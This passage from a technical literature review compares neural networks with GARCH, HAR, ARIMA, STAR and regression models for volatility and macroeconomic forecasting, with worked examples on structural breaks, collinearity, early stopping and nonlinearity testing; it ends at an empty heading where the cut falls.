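*Sector Volatility Prediction Performance Using GARCH Models and Artificial Neural Networks* (Nybo, 2020) examines which method suits which level of volatility. It sorts all US shares from 2005 to 2020 into five sectors and compares the best of several networks with the best of several GARCH models in each. The networks did better in the two calmest sectors, consumer durables and health. GARCH did better in the three more volatile sectors, which were technology, manufacturing and a mixed sector. Five sectors are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more than volatility, but the result is hard to reconcile with the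 usual claim that networks have a general advantage in turbulent markets.

The earlier studies that Nybo reviews also have mixed results. Donaldson and Kamstra found in 1997 that, in four large stock markets, a network captured differences between the effects of rises and falls that GARCH models missed. Hossain and colleagues found in 2009 that GARCH(1,1) beat a feedforward network in three of four markets.

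Better measurement has since made these comparisons more informative. Realised variance adds up the squared returns over short intervals within the day. If the variance is constant during the day, 78 five-minute returns estimate it with a standard error of about 16 per cent, against 141 per cent for a single squared daily return. The standard linear model for it is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Fulvio Corsi published in 2009:

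$$RV_{t+1} = b_0 + b_1 RV_t + b_2 \overline{RV}_t^{\,\text{week}} + b_3 \overline{RV}_t^{\,\text{month}} + u_{t+1}$$

The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model forecasts tomorrow's realised variance from today's value and the averages of the last week and month. It captures most of volatility's long memory with four coefficients.

Results from large recent studies still conflict on whether neural networks beat HAR models. Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2023), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Volatility Forecasting*, found that machine-learning methods, including neural networks, forecast the volatility of Dow Jones stocks better than HAR models, especially at longer horizons. Branco, Rubesam and Zevallos (2024), in *Forecasting realized volatility*, studied ten stock indices from 2000 to 2021 and found no general advantage of nonlinear methods over linear ones.

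In *HARd to Beat*, Audrino and Chassot (2024) carefully chose how much past data to fit the HAR model on and how often to re-estimate it, and found that machine-learning methods then failed to beat it on 1,455 shares. Some of the networks' reported wins may therefore have come from comparison with a poorly fitted linear model, as with Zhang and Qi's ARIMA model for industrial production. Poor fitting can't explain every win, since networks have more to gain when they receive extra predictors or train on many shares together.

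Goel, Pasricha and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting*, tested TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model from Google. Without further training, it was a reasonable baseline. When they kept fine-tuning it as new data arrived, it significantly outperformed traditional volatility models.

Returns are harder to forecast than volatility. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested pretrained models on daily share returns from many countries. The models performed poorly both as released and after fine-tuning, while models of the same type trained from scratch on financial data did substantially better. The difference between the two tasks is to be expected, because volatility is persistent, like many of the series on which a general model trains, but returns contain very little that any model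 can learn. Such tests also need data from after the pretraining period, because a model trained on data that includes the crash of March 2020 can't be fairly tested on forecasting it.

### Adapting to a structural break

After a break, a model's accuracy depends on how it uses the newest observations and how soon the forecaster refits it. Suppose a series that fluctuates around 100 suddenly shifts to 110 and stays there. Leaving noise aside, the forecast errors in the periods after the shift are:

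| Model, not refitted | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,1,0), the naive forecast | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = −0.8 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| ARIMA(1,0,0) with mean 100 and φ = 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The naive forecast recovers at once but also follows every random fluctuation. The second model moves a fifth of the way towards each new value, so it is steadier but recovers more slowly. The third keeps pulling its forecasts back towards a mean that no longer applies. A network trained on levels near 100 has the same problem. One trained on differences or normalised windows can recover as quickly as a differenced ARIMA model.

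Refitting corrects the coefficients, but the forecaster has to decide how much old data to keep. An expanding window, as in Kumar's study, keeps every past observation. If the mean shifts from 100 to 110, and the sample has 200 observations from before the shift and 50 from after it, the estimated mean is 102, which is 8 too low. A rolling window of the latest 50 observations gives about 110, with a standard error of 0.14 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. But if the mean had shifted by only 0.1, the expanding window would have been more accurate, because the larger sample would reduce random error by more than the old data would add in bias.

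Short windows suit small models, because fifty observations are enough to estimate a mean or an autoregression with two coefficients, but not a network with 61 weights. To adapt a network quickly, its builder can instead continue training from the old weights on recent data. The size and number of the training steps then determine how fast the old pattern loses its influence on the forecasts. Retraining from random starting weights can also change the forecasts even when the series has not changed.

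Shifts in the long-run variance make a GARCH model's estimated persistence, α₁ + β₁, too high, according to work by Lamoureux and Lastrapes that Arnerić and colleagues cite. If the variance is 1 for several years and then 9 for several more, a GARCH model with fixed coefficients can stay near both levels only if shocks have almost permanent effects. The model then forecasts high volatility for too long after an ordinary shock. Re-estimating on a rolling window helps once the window no longer spans the break.

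A pretrained model can adapt to some breaks without refitting if its training data included similar changes. In the volatility tests by Goel and colleagues, however, the pretrained model needed regular fine-tuning to outperform the traditional models.

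## Correlated inputs and the claim that networks tolerate them

Advocates of neural networks often list tolerance of multicollinearity as an advantage. Marquez (1992), in *Function approximation using neural networks*, made the typical argument that business data are full of noise, outliers and correlated predictors, which cause problems for regression but might not for a network.

Most of the evidence comes from regression on several predictors, such as forecasting electricity demand from prices and temperatures. Business forecasters call this causal forecasting, and Denton's *How Good Are Neural Networks For Causal Forecasting* (1995) is one of several papers that compare networks with traditional regression for this purpose. A univariate ARIMA model has no outside predictors, and its correlated inputs are the series' own lags, so results from causal forecasting may not apply to it.

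### Unstable coefficients and stable forecasts

Suppose a power company forecasts demand from the temperatures in two neighbouring towns, which have a correlation of 0.95. On most days both towns are warm or both are cold. The data reveal clearly what happens to demand when both warm up, but very little about what happens when only one does. In a linear regression, the variance of the estimated coefficient on input *j* is

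$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_j^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, *n* is the number of observations, *s*ⱼ² is the variance of the input, and *R*ⱼ² is the share of that variance that the other inputs explain. The last factor is the variance inflation factor, which equals 1 when the inputs are uncorrelated. For the two towns it is 1/(1 − 0.95²) = 10.3, so each coefficient's standard error is 3.2 times what it would be without the correlation.

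Forecasts are affected much less than the coefficients, because the errors in the two coefficients nearly cancel when the inputs move together, as on days when both towns are warm. The same is true of the lags of a trending series.

To see how nearly, rescale both temperatures to a variance of 1, then replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The sum has a variance of 1.95 and the difference a variance of 0.05. These two numbers are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the estimated effect has a variance of σ²/(*n*λ), which is 39 times as large for the difference as for the sum. But new data also vary along that direction with variance λ, so the error this adds to the forecasts has a variance of

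$$\lambda \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The eigenvalue cancels, so the rough rule for estimation error, σ²/*n* per coefficient, holds however strongly the inputs are correlated.

This holds only while the inputs keep moving together. With 100 observations, estimation error in the two coefficients adds about 1 per cent of the noise variance on a day when both towns are one standard deviation warmer than average. If one town is a standard deviation warmer and the other a standard deviation colder, it adds 40 per cent. *Collinearity*, a review and simulation study from ecology, warns that correlated inputs can distort predictions as well as estimates. It concludes that careful choice of variables and methods can reduce the problem but not solve it.

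### When the inputs are lags

Now take a series in which each value is 0.95 times the last one plus a shock, and regress it on its last two values. The two lags also have a correlation of 0.95, so the inflation factor is again 10.3 and the eigenvalues are again 1.95 and 0.05. (A series with a unit root is the extreme case.)

The inflation is less alarming here than it looks. With 100 observations, the coefficient on a single lag has a standard error of about 0.03. Adding the second lag raises this to 0.1, which is also the standard error for a series with no autocorrelation. A highly autocorrelated series varies widely relative to its shocks, which makes a single coefficient unusually easy to estimate, but adding the second lag removes this advantage.

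Lags also keep moving together almost by construction, since today's first lag is tomorrow's second. A sudden jump is an exception because it reaches the first lag before the second. If the series jumps above its mean by ten times the standard deviation of its shocks, an error of 0.1 in the first lag's coefficient shifts the next forecast by as much as a typical shock.

The Box-Jenkins method has standard remedies for correlated lags. The selection criterion tends to drop a lag that adds nothing, and differencing removes most of the correlation. In the series above, the correlation between neighbouring changes is only −0.025. Correlated lags are therefore a weak reason to prefer a network to an ARIMA model.

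### Early stopping as shrinkage

The claim that networks tolerate correlated inputs still has some basis in how they are trained. Researchers often stop training a network before it has fully fitted the data. In a linear model, this early stopping has nearly the same effect as ridge regression, a standard treatment for collinearity. Ridge regression adds *k* times the sum of the squared coefficients to the average squared error, which pulls the coefficients towards zero.

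Suppose training starts from zero weights and moves downhill at a learning rate η. Each step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap to the least-squares solution along a direction with eigenvalue λ. After *t* steps, training has learned the fraction

$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

of the full least-squares effect. The corresponding fraction for ridge regression is λ/(λ + *k*), and a penalty of about 1/(η*t*) gives similar results. For the two lags, with η = 0.1:

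| Method | Common movement, λ = 1.95 | Difference, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 89% | 5% |
| 50 steps | over 99.9% | 22% |
| 500 steps | over 99.9% | 92% |
| Ridge regression, *k* = 0.2 | 91% | 20% |

After 50 steps the model has learned nearly everything about the inputs' common movement, where the data are informative, and little about their difference, where least squares mostly fits noise. If both inputs have equal effects, stopping there loses nothing, and the prediction error from estimating two coefficients falls from 2σ²/*n* to about 1.05σ²/*n*.

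For the autoregression, however, stopping at 50 steps makes forecasts worse. The correct weights are 0.95 on the first lag and 0 on the second, but the half-trained model has weights of about 0.58 and 0.37, so it averages the last two values instead of using only the latest. Its expected squared error is 14 per cent above the minimum. With 100 observations, stopping early reduces estimation error, but this lowers the expected squared error by less than 1 per cent. Training would have to run for a little over 300 steps to bring the excess error below 1 per cent. With differenced inputs, the two eigenvalues are almost equal, so training converges at about the same speed in both directions. This is a further reason to difference a series before giving it to a network.

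The formula is exact only for a linear model. In a network with hidden units, the directions and their eigenvalues change as the weights change, but the network still tends to learn the strongest patterns first.

Hidden units also add collinearity of their own. The network's output is a linear combination of the hidden units, and units that receive the same inputs often rise and fall together. Cheng, Khomtchouk and colleagues (2018) argue that networks are essentially polynomial regressions, and used this view to predict and then confirm a previously unreported multicollinearity property of networks. Polynomial terms are a familiar source of collinearity. If *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its correlation with *x*² is 0.97, which gives an inflation factor of 16 with a single input. Such collinearity probably contributed to the unstable weights in the airline networks, which often failed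 to converge, as Thielbar and Dickey note.

### Marquez's test of collinearity

Marquez tested the claim directly with simulated data, which were independent observations from known functions, not time series. For each condition, Marquez drew 100 training samples, usually of 60 points, and fitted three models to each sample: a network, a least-squares regression with the correct functional form, and a method that averages the outputs of similar training examples. At low, medium and high noise, the true function explained about 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the variance.

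The networks started with two hidden layers, the first with four units and the second with two. During training, Marquez added a penalty on the weights, raised it in steps, removed connections that were no longer needed, and then lowered the penalty back to zero. The regressions had no penalty, but they had the larger advantage of using the correct formula, which a forecaster seldom knows.

In the collinearity experiment the output was the sum of two inputs plus noise. The first input explained 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the variance of the second. These are the mean absolute percentage errors with low noise, on test data with the same noise and on test data without any:

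| Variance the inputs share | Inflation factor | Network, noisy test | Regression, noisy test | Network, noise-free test | Regression, noise-free test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5.05 | 4.84 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 7.15 | 9.34 | 2.85 | 8.00 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 7.27 | 7.75 | 2.98 | 5.69 |
| 90% | 10 | 7.21 | 6.65 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

On noisy test data, the network did better than the regression when collinearity was low and worse when it was high, the reverse of the common claim. With medium or high noise, the regression did slightly better at all three levels of collinearity.

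The regression's error fell as collinearity rose, which theory doesn't predict and Marquez doesn't explain. A regression with the correct form should have had a noise-free error of 1 to 2 per cent in every row, because the test data had the same correlation as the training data. An error of 8 per cent is far too large to come from estimating three coefficients on 60 points with little noise.

The pattern fits a regression that in effect left out the second input. Such a regression would miss whatever part of the second input the first does not explain, so its noise-free errors would be proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, or roughly 2.6 to 2 to 1. Marquez's figures are in the ratio 2.7 to 1.9 to 1. The omission is inferred from these numbers, since Marquez describes the regression as the true model, but other tables in the thesis also contain apparent mistakes. Several noise-free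 errors for the averaging method are identical to the regression's, although the test statistics beside them imply errors of 17 to 19 per cent. If the regression was faulty, the network's better result at low collinearity is weak evidence in its favour.

The network's own results look sound. Its error, training length and final size hardly changed with collinearity. When noise was low, the final network had about 22 weights at all three levels of collinearity. Marquez concluded that multicollinearity has little or no effect on networks. A correct linear regression would have been just as unaffected, for the reason given above. Marquez's design didn't include test data in which the inputs stop moving together, which would be needed to tell the two methods apart.

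### Functional form, sample size and outliers

Marquez's main experiment varied the function that generated the data. With a linear or square-root function, the network's error was within half a percentage point of the correct regression's at every noise level. With a squared function the network did badly, with an error of 78.1 per cent under high noise, against 47.3 for the correct regression and 47.9 for a straight line. The straight line did so well because most of the inputs lay between 3 and 7, where a square is close to linear. Marquez suspected that training had become stuck in poor solutions, and suggested turning the data upside down so that the curve would bend the other way. Current training methods would probably handle such a simple curve, but the result shows that networks of that period could do worse than a linear model even when the true function was nonlinear.

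To study sample size, Marquez used a linear function and trained on 15, 30 or 60 points. With low noise, the network's error was 7.93 per cent and the regression's 6.70 for 15 points, falling to 5.41 and 5.01 for 60. With high noise, the two were close at every size, at 19.17 and 18.78 for 15 points and 13.64 and 13.16 for 60. Noise therefore reduced the network's relative disadvantage, as in the 1991 simulation by Marquez and colleagues, but a small sample did not favour the network. Both methods' errors fell by more than the extra data can explain. Estimating two coefficients from 15 points should raise the average error by only 6 or 7 per cent, so some of the fall is probably due to differences between the test samples.

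Outliers did the most damage. Marquez moved one or two of the 60 training points two or four standard deviations away from their expected values and added no outliers to the test data.

| Outliers in training data | Network, high noise | Regression, high noise | Network, low noise | Regression, low noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.64 | 13.16 | 5.41 | 5.01 |
| One of 2 standard deviations | 13.79 | 13.20 | 5.39 | 5.07 |
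| Two of 2 standard deviations | 13.90 | 13.25 | 5.42 | 5.18 |
| One of 4 standard deviations | 15.56 | 13.26 | 6.75 | 5.24 |
| Two of 4 standard deviations | 18.76 | 13.45 | 9.64 | 5.65 |

Small outliers made little difference to either method. Two large ones raised the network's error by more than a third under high noise and by more than three-quarters under low noise, while the regression's rose by 2 and 13 per cent respectively. Both methods minimise squared error, so an outlier pulls on both. A straight line can only tilt slightly towards the outlier, but a network can bend to fit it. With low noise, networks kept an average of about 12 weights without outliers and almost 23 with two large ones.

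Individual networks varied widely around the average. The standard error of the network's result rose from 0.06 to 1.52 percentage points under high noise. Since each result averages 100 networks, individual errors must have had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Most of the networks were probably fine, and a few had very large errors. Training several networks and taking the median of their forecasts would remove much of the risk of relying on a bad one.

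An outlier does even more harm in a time series, because it appears once as a value to predict and again as an input for every lag. A forecaster can correct for it with either method, but has to look for it first.

### Other rivals and other kinds of bad data

De Veaux and Ungar (1994), in *Multicollinearity*, compared neural networks with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that builds a curve from straight pieces and chooses a predictor for each piece. MARS was more accurate and much faster on many of their test problems, but networks were more accurate when the predictors were correlated. MARS had trouble choosing among correlated predictors and networks did not, which De Veaux and Ungar attributed to the networks' redundant design.

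The explanation is plausible. When two predictors are almost identical, a small change in the data can change which one a method selects, and a method that selects only one loses whatever the other could add. A network can spread its weight over both, but so can an ordinary regression that includes both predictors. The result is therefore evidence against selecting variables one at a time, not against linear models. De Veaux and Ungar also made MARS more accurate on data from a polymer factory by first replacing the predictors with a smaller number of principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations such as the sum and difference in the temperature example.

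Tolerating errors in the inputs is different from tolerating correlated inputs, though the literature sometimes treats the first as evidence of the second. Bansal, Kauffman and Weitz (1993), in *Comparing the Performance of Regression and Neural Networks as Data Quality Varies*, forecast how quickly American homeowners would pay off their mortgages early. They had 1,170 monthly observations on 38 mortgage-backed securities and eight predictors, including the age of the mortgages and the gap between their interest rates and current ones. After fitting a regression and a network to half the data, they altered 4, 8 or 12 per cent of the values in the other half by between 5 and 20 per cent. The regression became significantly less accurate as either the number or the size of the errors grew, while the number of errors had no significant effect on the network's accuracy.

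Collinearity could be part of the reason, although Bansal and colleagues did not vary it. Suppose a regression gives two nearly identical inputs weights of 5 and −4. When both inputs rise by 1, the forecast rises by 1, but an error of 1 in the first input alone shifts the forecast by 5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same error shifts it by only 0.6. Any method that shrinks the weights reduces this sensitivity to input errors, in a network or a regression.

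They also concluded that regression was more accurate on the unaltered data, but they compared the regression's fit to the training half (70.7 per cent of the variance explained) with the network's forecasts for the other half (67.9 per cent). They split the observations at random, so both halves covered the same months and neither figure measures accuracy in later months.

Several other comparisons favour networks over multiple regression. Zhao lists a 1993 study of stock rankings by Refenes and colleagues and Goh's 1998 forecasts of construction demand in Singapore. The result can also depend on the type of regression used. Marquez cites a 1991 study of airline performance by Duliba, in which a network beat a random-effects regression but not a fixed-effects one. Business predictors are usually correlated, but researchers using real data can't vary the correlation while holding everything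 else fixed, so they can't attribute these wins to tolerance of collinearity.

A fairer test would give the linear model the same kind of shrinkage as the network, using ridge regression or the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets some to zero. Gu, Kelly and Xiu did this in a 2020 study of monthly returns on US shares, with more than 900 predictors, many of them closely related. Ordinary regression on all the predictors increased the squared error by 3.46 per cent compared with always forecasting a return of zero. The elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, reduced it by 0.11 per cent, and the best network, which also used a penalty and early stopping, reduced it by 0.40 per cent. Shrinkage alone accounts for more than nine-tenths of the gap between ordinary regression and the network. The network's lead over the elastic net is small in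 absolute terms, but Gu and colleagues considered it economically valuable because returns are so hard to predict. They traced it to nonlinear interactions among the predictors.

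## Nonlinear structure and models that combine both methods

Differencing, better-chosen lags and shrinkage can all improve a linear model, but none of them lets it represent a nonlinear pattern. A neural network can represent one, which gives it an advantage in principle. How much it gains in practice depends on how strong the pattern is and how many observations there are to estimate it from.

### What universal approximation promises

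Around 1989 several mathematicians proved that networks with a single hidden layer are universal approximators. With enough hidden units and suitable weights, such a network can approximate any continuous function of the past values to within any chosen tolerance, everywhere in a bounded range of inputs. Researchers generally give this theorem as their reason for using networks, according to Medeiros and Teräsvirta (2001) in *Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks*.

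The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but not that a fitting routine will find them. It doesn't specify how many hidden units a given function needs, and it doesn't apply outside the chosen range. Polynomials have the same approximation property, yet few forecasters would trust a tenth-degree polynomial to predict next month's sales. The theorem also assumes the function is known, but a forecaster has only noisy observations of it.

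Halbert White dealt with the noise in 1990 by proving that a network can estimate the conditional mean consistently. The conditional mean is the average of the next value given the past, and no forecast has a lower expected squared error. But consistency only describes what happens as the sample grows without limit and the network grows with it. In 1994 Andrew Barron worked out a bound for finite samples of independent observations. For a suitably smooth function, *H* hidden units, *p* inputs and *T* observations, the expected squared distance between the fitted network and the function is at most of the order of

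$$\frac{C^2}{H} + \frac{Hp}{T}\log T$$

where *C* measures how sharply the function varies. The first term is approximation error and the second is estimation error. Going from four hidden units to eight halves the first and doubles the second. Universal approximation concerns only the first.

### How much there is to gain

Let *m* be the conditional mean, *L* the best linear forecast and σ² the variance of the noise. The linear forecast then has an expected squared error of

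$$\sigma^2 + E\big[(m - L)^2\big]$$

The second term is the most a network can gain from the same inputs, and it is zero if the conditional mean is linear.

At the other extreme is the series in which each value is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the previous value. Starting from 0.3, it continues 0.84, 0.538, 0.994. Its autocorrelations are all zero, so an ARIMA model would treat it as noise and forecast the mean of 0.5 every time, with an average squared error of 0.125. A network with a few hidden units can learn the parabola and predict the next value almost perfectly. It can't forecast far ahead, though, because a small error roughly doubles with each step. An error of 0.001 makes the forecast useless after about ten steps.

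Most series lie much closer to the linear end. By the rough rule from earlier sections, each fitted weight adds 1/*T* of the noise variance to the expected squared forecast error. A network with 61 weights has 59 more than an autoregression with two coefficients. If modelling the nonlinear part reduces that error by 50 per cent of the noise variance, the network matches the autoregression at about 120 observations. At 5 per cent it needs about 1,200, and at 1 per cent about 5,900. Penalties and early stopping reduce these numbers, but modelling the nonlinear part still has to remove more error than estimating the extra weights adds.

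This is why a linear autoregression was so hard to beat in Vaičiūnaitė's simulations and in many of Thielbar and Dickey's.

Sunspot numbers rise faster than they fall. Medeiros, Teräsvirta and Rech fitted a network with two hidden units to them in 2006, then used that network to generate 100 artificial series of 600 values each. On these series, a linear autoregression with ten lags had one-step errors (RMSE) 33 per cent above those of the network that generated the data. Networks built with two automatic procedures had errors 17 and 2 per cent above. Both procedures selected hidden units from a list of 1,002 candidates that included the two correct ones, which made their task easier.

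### The Santa Fe competition

Neil Gershenfeld and Andreas Weigend ran the Santa Fe competition in the early 1990s with time series from several sciences. Entrants received 1,000 measurements of a laser's intensity and had to forecast the next 100. The laser was chaotic but had very little noise. Its oscillations grew steadily and then suddenly collapsed. A stationary linear model can't reproduce this pattern because its long-range forecasts approach the mean.

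Eric Wan's network won, with a squared error of about 3 per cent of the variance. Tim Sauer came second with about 8 per cent. He found earlier stretches that resembled the latest one and fitted a local linear model to what followed them. Several other entrants also used networks and did far worse, so even on this favourable series the result depended on who built the network. A network also did best on a computer-generated series of 100,000 values.

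A long series helps only if it contains a pattern to find. The series of exchange rates between the Swiss franc and the dollar was also long, with about 30,000 quotations. Networks fitted the training data better than a forecast of no change, but they had no advantage over it out of sample.

Networks no longer need 1,000 observations of a chaotic system to forecast it. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2025), Yuanzhao Zhang and William Gilpin gave pretrained forecasting models short stretches of data from 135 simulated systems. Without further training, the models were competitive with networks trained on each system, particularly when training data was scarce. In a second 2025 paper, *Context parroting*, they tested a much simpler method that finds the earlier stretch most like the latest one and copies what came next. It scored higher than leading pretrained models and used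 a tiny fraction of the computation. Sauer's entry worked on a similar principle, so the benchmark for nonlinear series should include a method of this kind as well as ARIMA.

### Testing for nonlinearity first

A forecaster can test whether a series contains any nonlinearity before fitting a network. The obvious approach is to add one hidden unit to a linear autoregression and test whether it helps. In the notation of Medeiros and Teräsvirta, the unit contributes

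$$\lambda\, F\big(\gamma(\omega' x_t - c)\big)$$

where *F* is the logistic curve, *x* contains the lags and γ sets the steepness. If γ is zero, the unit always returns ½ and has no effect. But λ, ω and *c* can then take any values without changing the fit, and standard tests don't allow for that.

The way round this is to replace the hidden unit with a third-order Taylor expansion around γ = 0, which turns it into squares, cubes and products of the lags. The test then needs only ordinary regressions:

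1. Regress the series on a constant and its *p* lags, and call the sum of squared residuals SSR₀.
2. Regress these residuals on the same constant and lags plus all products of two or three lags, including squares and cubes. Call the new sum of squared residuals SSR₁.
3. Compute the statistic below and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with *m* degrees of freedom, where *m* is the number of products.

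$$LM = T\,\frac{SSR_0 - SSR_1}{SSR_0}$$

Two lags give three second-order products and four third-order products, so *m* is 7. If there are 200 observations and the sum of squares falls from 100 to 91, the statistic is 18. This is above the 5 per cent limit of 14.1, so the test rejects linearity. For small samples, Medeiros and Teräsvirta recommend an F version because the chi-squared version rejects too often.

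The number of products grows quickly. The thirteen lags of the airline network would give 546 products, but only 119 months of data are usable, so the analyst has to discard most of the lags first.

If the first test does not reject linearity, the analyst keeps the linear model. If it does, the analyst fits a network with one hidden unit, tests for a second in the same way, and continues adding units until a test does not reject. *Modelling and Forecasting Economic Time Series* (Rech, 2002) halves the significance level at every step, so each further unit requires stronger evidence.

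A network may not forecast much better even when the test rejects linearity. With 20,000 observations, an improvement in fit of only 0.1 per cent gives a statistic of 20, which is significant with two lags. The test also assumes constant variance, so GARCH effects can cause false rejections.

Rech compared networks built this way with linear models and with networks built by other methods, on 30 series at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 periods. Twelve of the series were economic, and the rest included river flows, temperatures and ozone concentrations. The linear models forecast better than the networks. Among the networks, those built by testing were much smaller than the others and performed well in comparison.

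### Nine US variables in real time

The largest comparisons of this kind use macroeconomic data. Swanson and White (1995), in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, forecast nine quarterly US variables, including real national product, unemployment and corporate bond yields. They used only figures as first published, so later revisions could not influence the forecasts. They estimated each model on rolling windows of about 40 to 76 quarters and made 45 forecasts, for 1982 to 1993, at horizons of one quarter and one year.

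One set of linear models kept the same variables and lags throughout. A second set was "adaptive", meaning that a selection criterion chose the variables and lags again every quarter. For the networks, which were also adaptive, the procedure first chose a linear regression and fixed its coefficients, then added up to five hidden units, one at a time, as long as the criterion improved.

The networks had the lowest mean squared error only for net exports. They best predicted direction in 3 of 18 cases, all at the one-year horizon. Adaptive linear models often did better than the other methods, including the networks. At one quarter ahead, a forecast of no change had the lowest squared error for real national product, industrial production and bond yields. Swanson and White concluded that choosing the model again each quarter was promising, but found little evidence that nonlinearity helped.

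By the selection criterion itself, however, the network was the best model for every variable. The criterion was Schwarz's,

$$SIC = \log s^2 + \frac{k \log n}{n}$$

where *s*² is the residual variance, *k* the number of parameters and *n* the length of the window. With 76 quarters, an extra term has to reduce the residual variance by about 5.5 per cent to be accepted. A single useless term does this about 4 per cent of the time. But three variables with five lags each provide 15 candidates, and if all 15 were useless and independent, at least one would pass with a probability of about 44 per cent. A stepwise search through hidden units has even more opportunities to find a chance pattern. This probably explains much of the gap between the networks' fit and their forecasts.

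Data preparation may also have mattered. In the first draft, from March 1995, Swanson and White used all nine variables in levels and reported in the abstract that adaptive models in general often outperformed the alternatives. In the revision a year later, they used growth rates for five of the variables, and in the abstract they credited the better performance to adaptive linear models.

### Hundreds of macroeconomic series

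Results from nine variables could easily be due to chance. Stock and Watson (1999), in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, used 49 methods to forecast 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1996, at horizons of 1, 6 and 12 months. The methods were linear autoregressions, exponential smoothing, neural networks and smooth transition autoregressions. They re-estimated every model as they moved through the data.

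A smooth transition autoregression (STAR) moves gradually between two linear models. With one lag it is

$$y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1} + \theta\, y_{t-1}\, F\big(\gamma(y_{t-1} - c)\big) + \varepsilon_t$$

The coefficient on the last value is close to φ when that value is far below *c* and close to φ + θ when it is far above. The model can therefore describe an economy that behaves differently in recessions and expansions, and it uses far fewer coefficients than most networks.

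The best single method was a linear autoregression that used a unit-root test to decide whether to difference the series. In one of the rankings, the best neural network came about tenth, and the best STAR model usually came lower. But when Stock and Watson combined the forecasts of all the nonlinear models, the combination was among the five most accurate methods for about half the series at one month ahead, more often than any other method. At 6 and 12 months, it was in the top five for only about a third of the series, and combinations of linear models did about as well. The series seem to have contained some useful nonlinearity, but too little for any one model to estimate reliably.

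In 2002, Massimiliano Marcellino compared 58 models on 480 series from euro area countries and found similarly uneven results. No network or STAR model was in the overall top ten, but nonlinear models reached the top ten for individual series more often than linear ones did. The nonlinear models were sometimes very good and sometimes very poor, and a ranking by average performance hides the good results.

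Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005), in *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions, and neural networks*, specified each model more carefully than Stock and Watson. Using 47 monthly series from the G7 countries, they tested for linearity and reselected each model's form every year. These STAR models generally did better than linear autoregressions and better than STAR models with a fixed form, while the neural networks' results were mixed. Part of the disagreement with Stock and Watson therefore comes from how the nonlinear models were specified.

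### Two studies in favour of networks

Moody (1995), in *Economic Forecasting*, reported much larger gains for networks. Moody forecast the growth of US industrial production, training the models on data from 1950 to 1979 and testing them on the next ten years. The table gives squared errors relative to the variance of growth in the training period.

| Months ahead | Pruned network | Regression on several indicators | Autoregression, 14 lags | Average past growth |
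|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 1.38 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.12 |

At six months the regression was much worse than forecasting average growth, which suggests that it was overfitted or that its relationships had changed. The pruning removed whole components of the network's weight matrices, called eigennodes, rather than individual weights, and targeted those whose removal most reduced the estimated prediction error. Nothing in the comparison indicates that the regression was simplified in a similar way. Moody also writes that the nonlinearity in networks for such series tends to be mild, so the pruning may explain more of the gap than the hidden units do, as shrinkage did in the study by Gu and colleagues. The twelve-month result is also less certain than it looks, because ten years contain only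 ten separate twelve-month periods.

In *Forecasting GDP Growth Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Tkacz and Hu (1999) used Canadian data from 1968 to 1998 to forecast output growth from interest rates, money growth and share prices. They had good reason to expect nonlinearity because several studies had found that tight monetary policy slows an economy more than loose policy stimulates it. The networks did not significantly improve on the linear models one quarter ahead. For growth over four quarters, the best networks had an RMSE 15 to 19 per cent below that of the linear models, a significant difference.

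Tkacz and Hu had only 30 years of quarterly data, so they left out the validation sample they would normally have used to check a network before forecasting. The reported gain is for the best networks, so it probably overstates what a forecaster choosing a network in advance would have achieved. An effect only at the longer horizon is still plausible, because quarterly growth is noisy and policy takes time to work.

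### Patterns that appear only rarely

A strong nonlinear pattern can have little effect on the average error if it appears only occasionally. In 1998 Montgomery and colleagues found that two nonlinear models forecast US unemployment better than a linear one when unemployment was rising quickly, but not at other times. If such episodes make up a tenth of the test period and the nonlinear model cuts squared error by 20 per cent during them, overall squared error falls by about 2 per cent when errors are otherwise equal. The reduction is greater if errors are larger during the episodes, as they often are.

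Lundbergh and Teräsvirta examined this in 2002 with a simulated STAR series that fluctuates around −1.9 or 1.9 and occasionally moves from one level to the other. Only 6,282 of the million observations came during a large shift. They took the 1,000 observations ending at each of these points and forecast the next 20 values, so they compared forecasts only where nonlinearity mattered.

With its true coefficients, the STAR model forecast better than a linear autoregression on differences. It lost that lead beyond 13 periods ahead when its coefficients were estimated. A thousand observations contain only about six shift observations on average, which is very little data for estimating the coefficients. The differenced linear model was misspecified, but it adapted quickly to the new level after a shift, as it does after a structural break.

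More predictors can make nonlinear effects easier to use. *How is machine learning useful for macroeconomic forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe et al., 2022) separated the effect of nonlinearity from those of shrinkage, tuning and the choice of loss function. It found that nonlinearity contributed most to the gains in forecast accuracy, especially when uncertainty and financial stress were high. This is some of the best evidence for using flexible models in volatile times. However, the nonlinear methods were mainly random forests and kernel regressions, so the study doesn't show that a neural network would do equally well.

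### Replacing implausible forecasts

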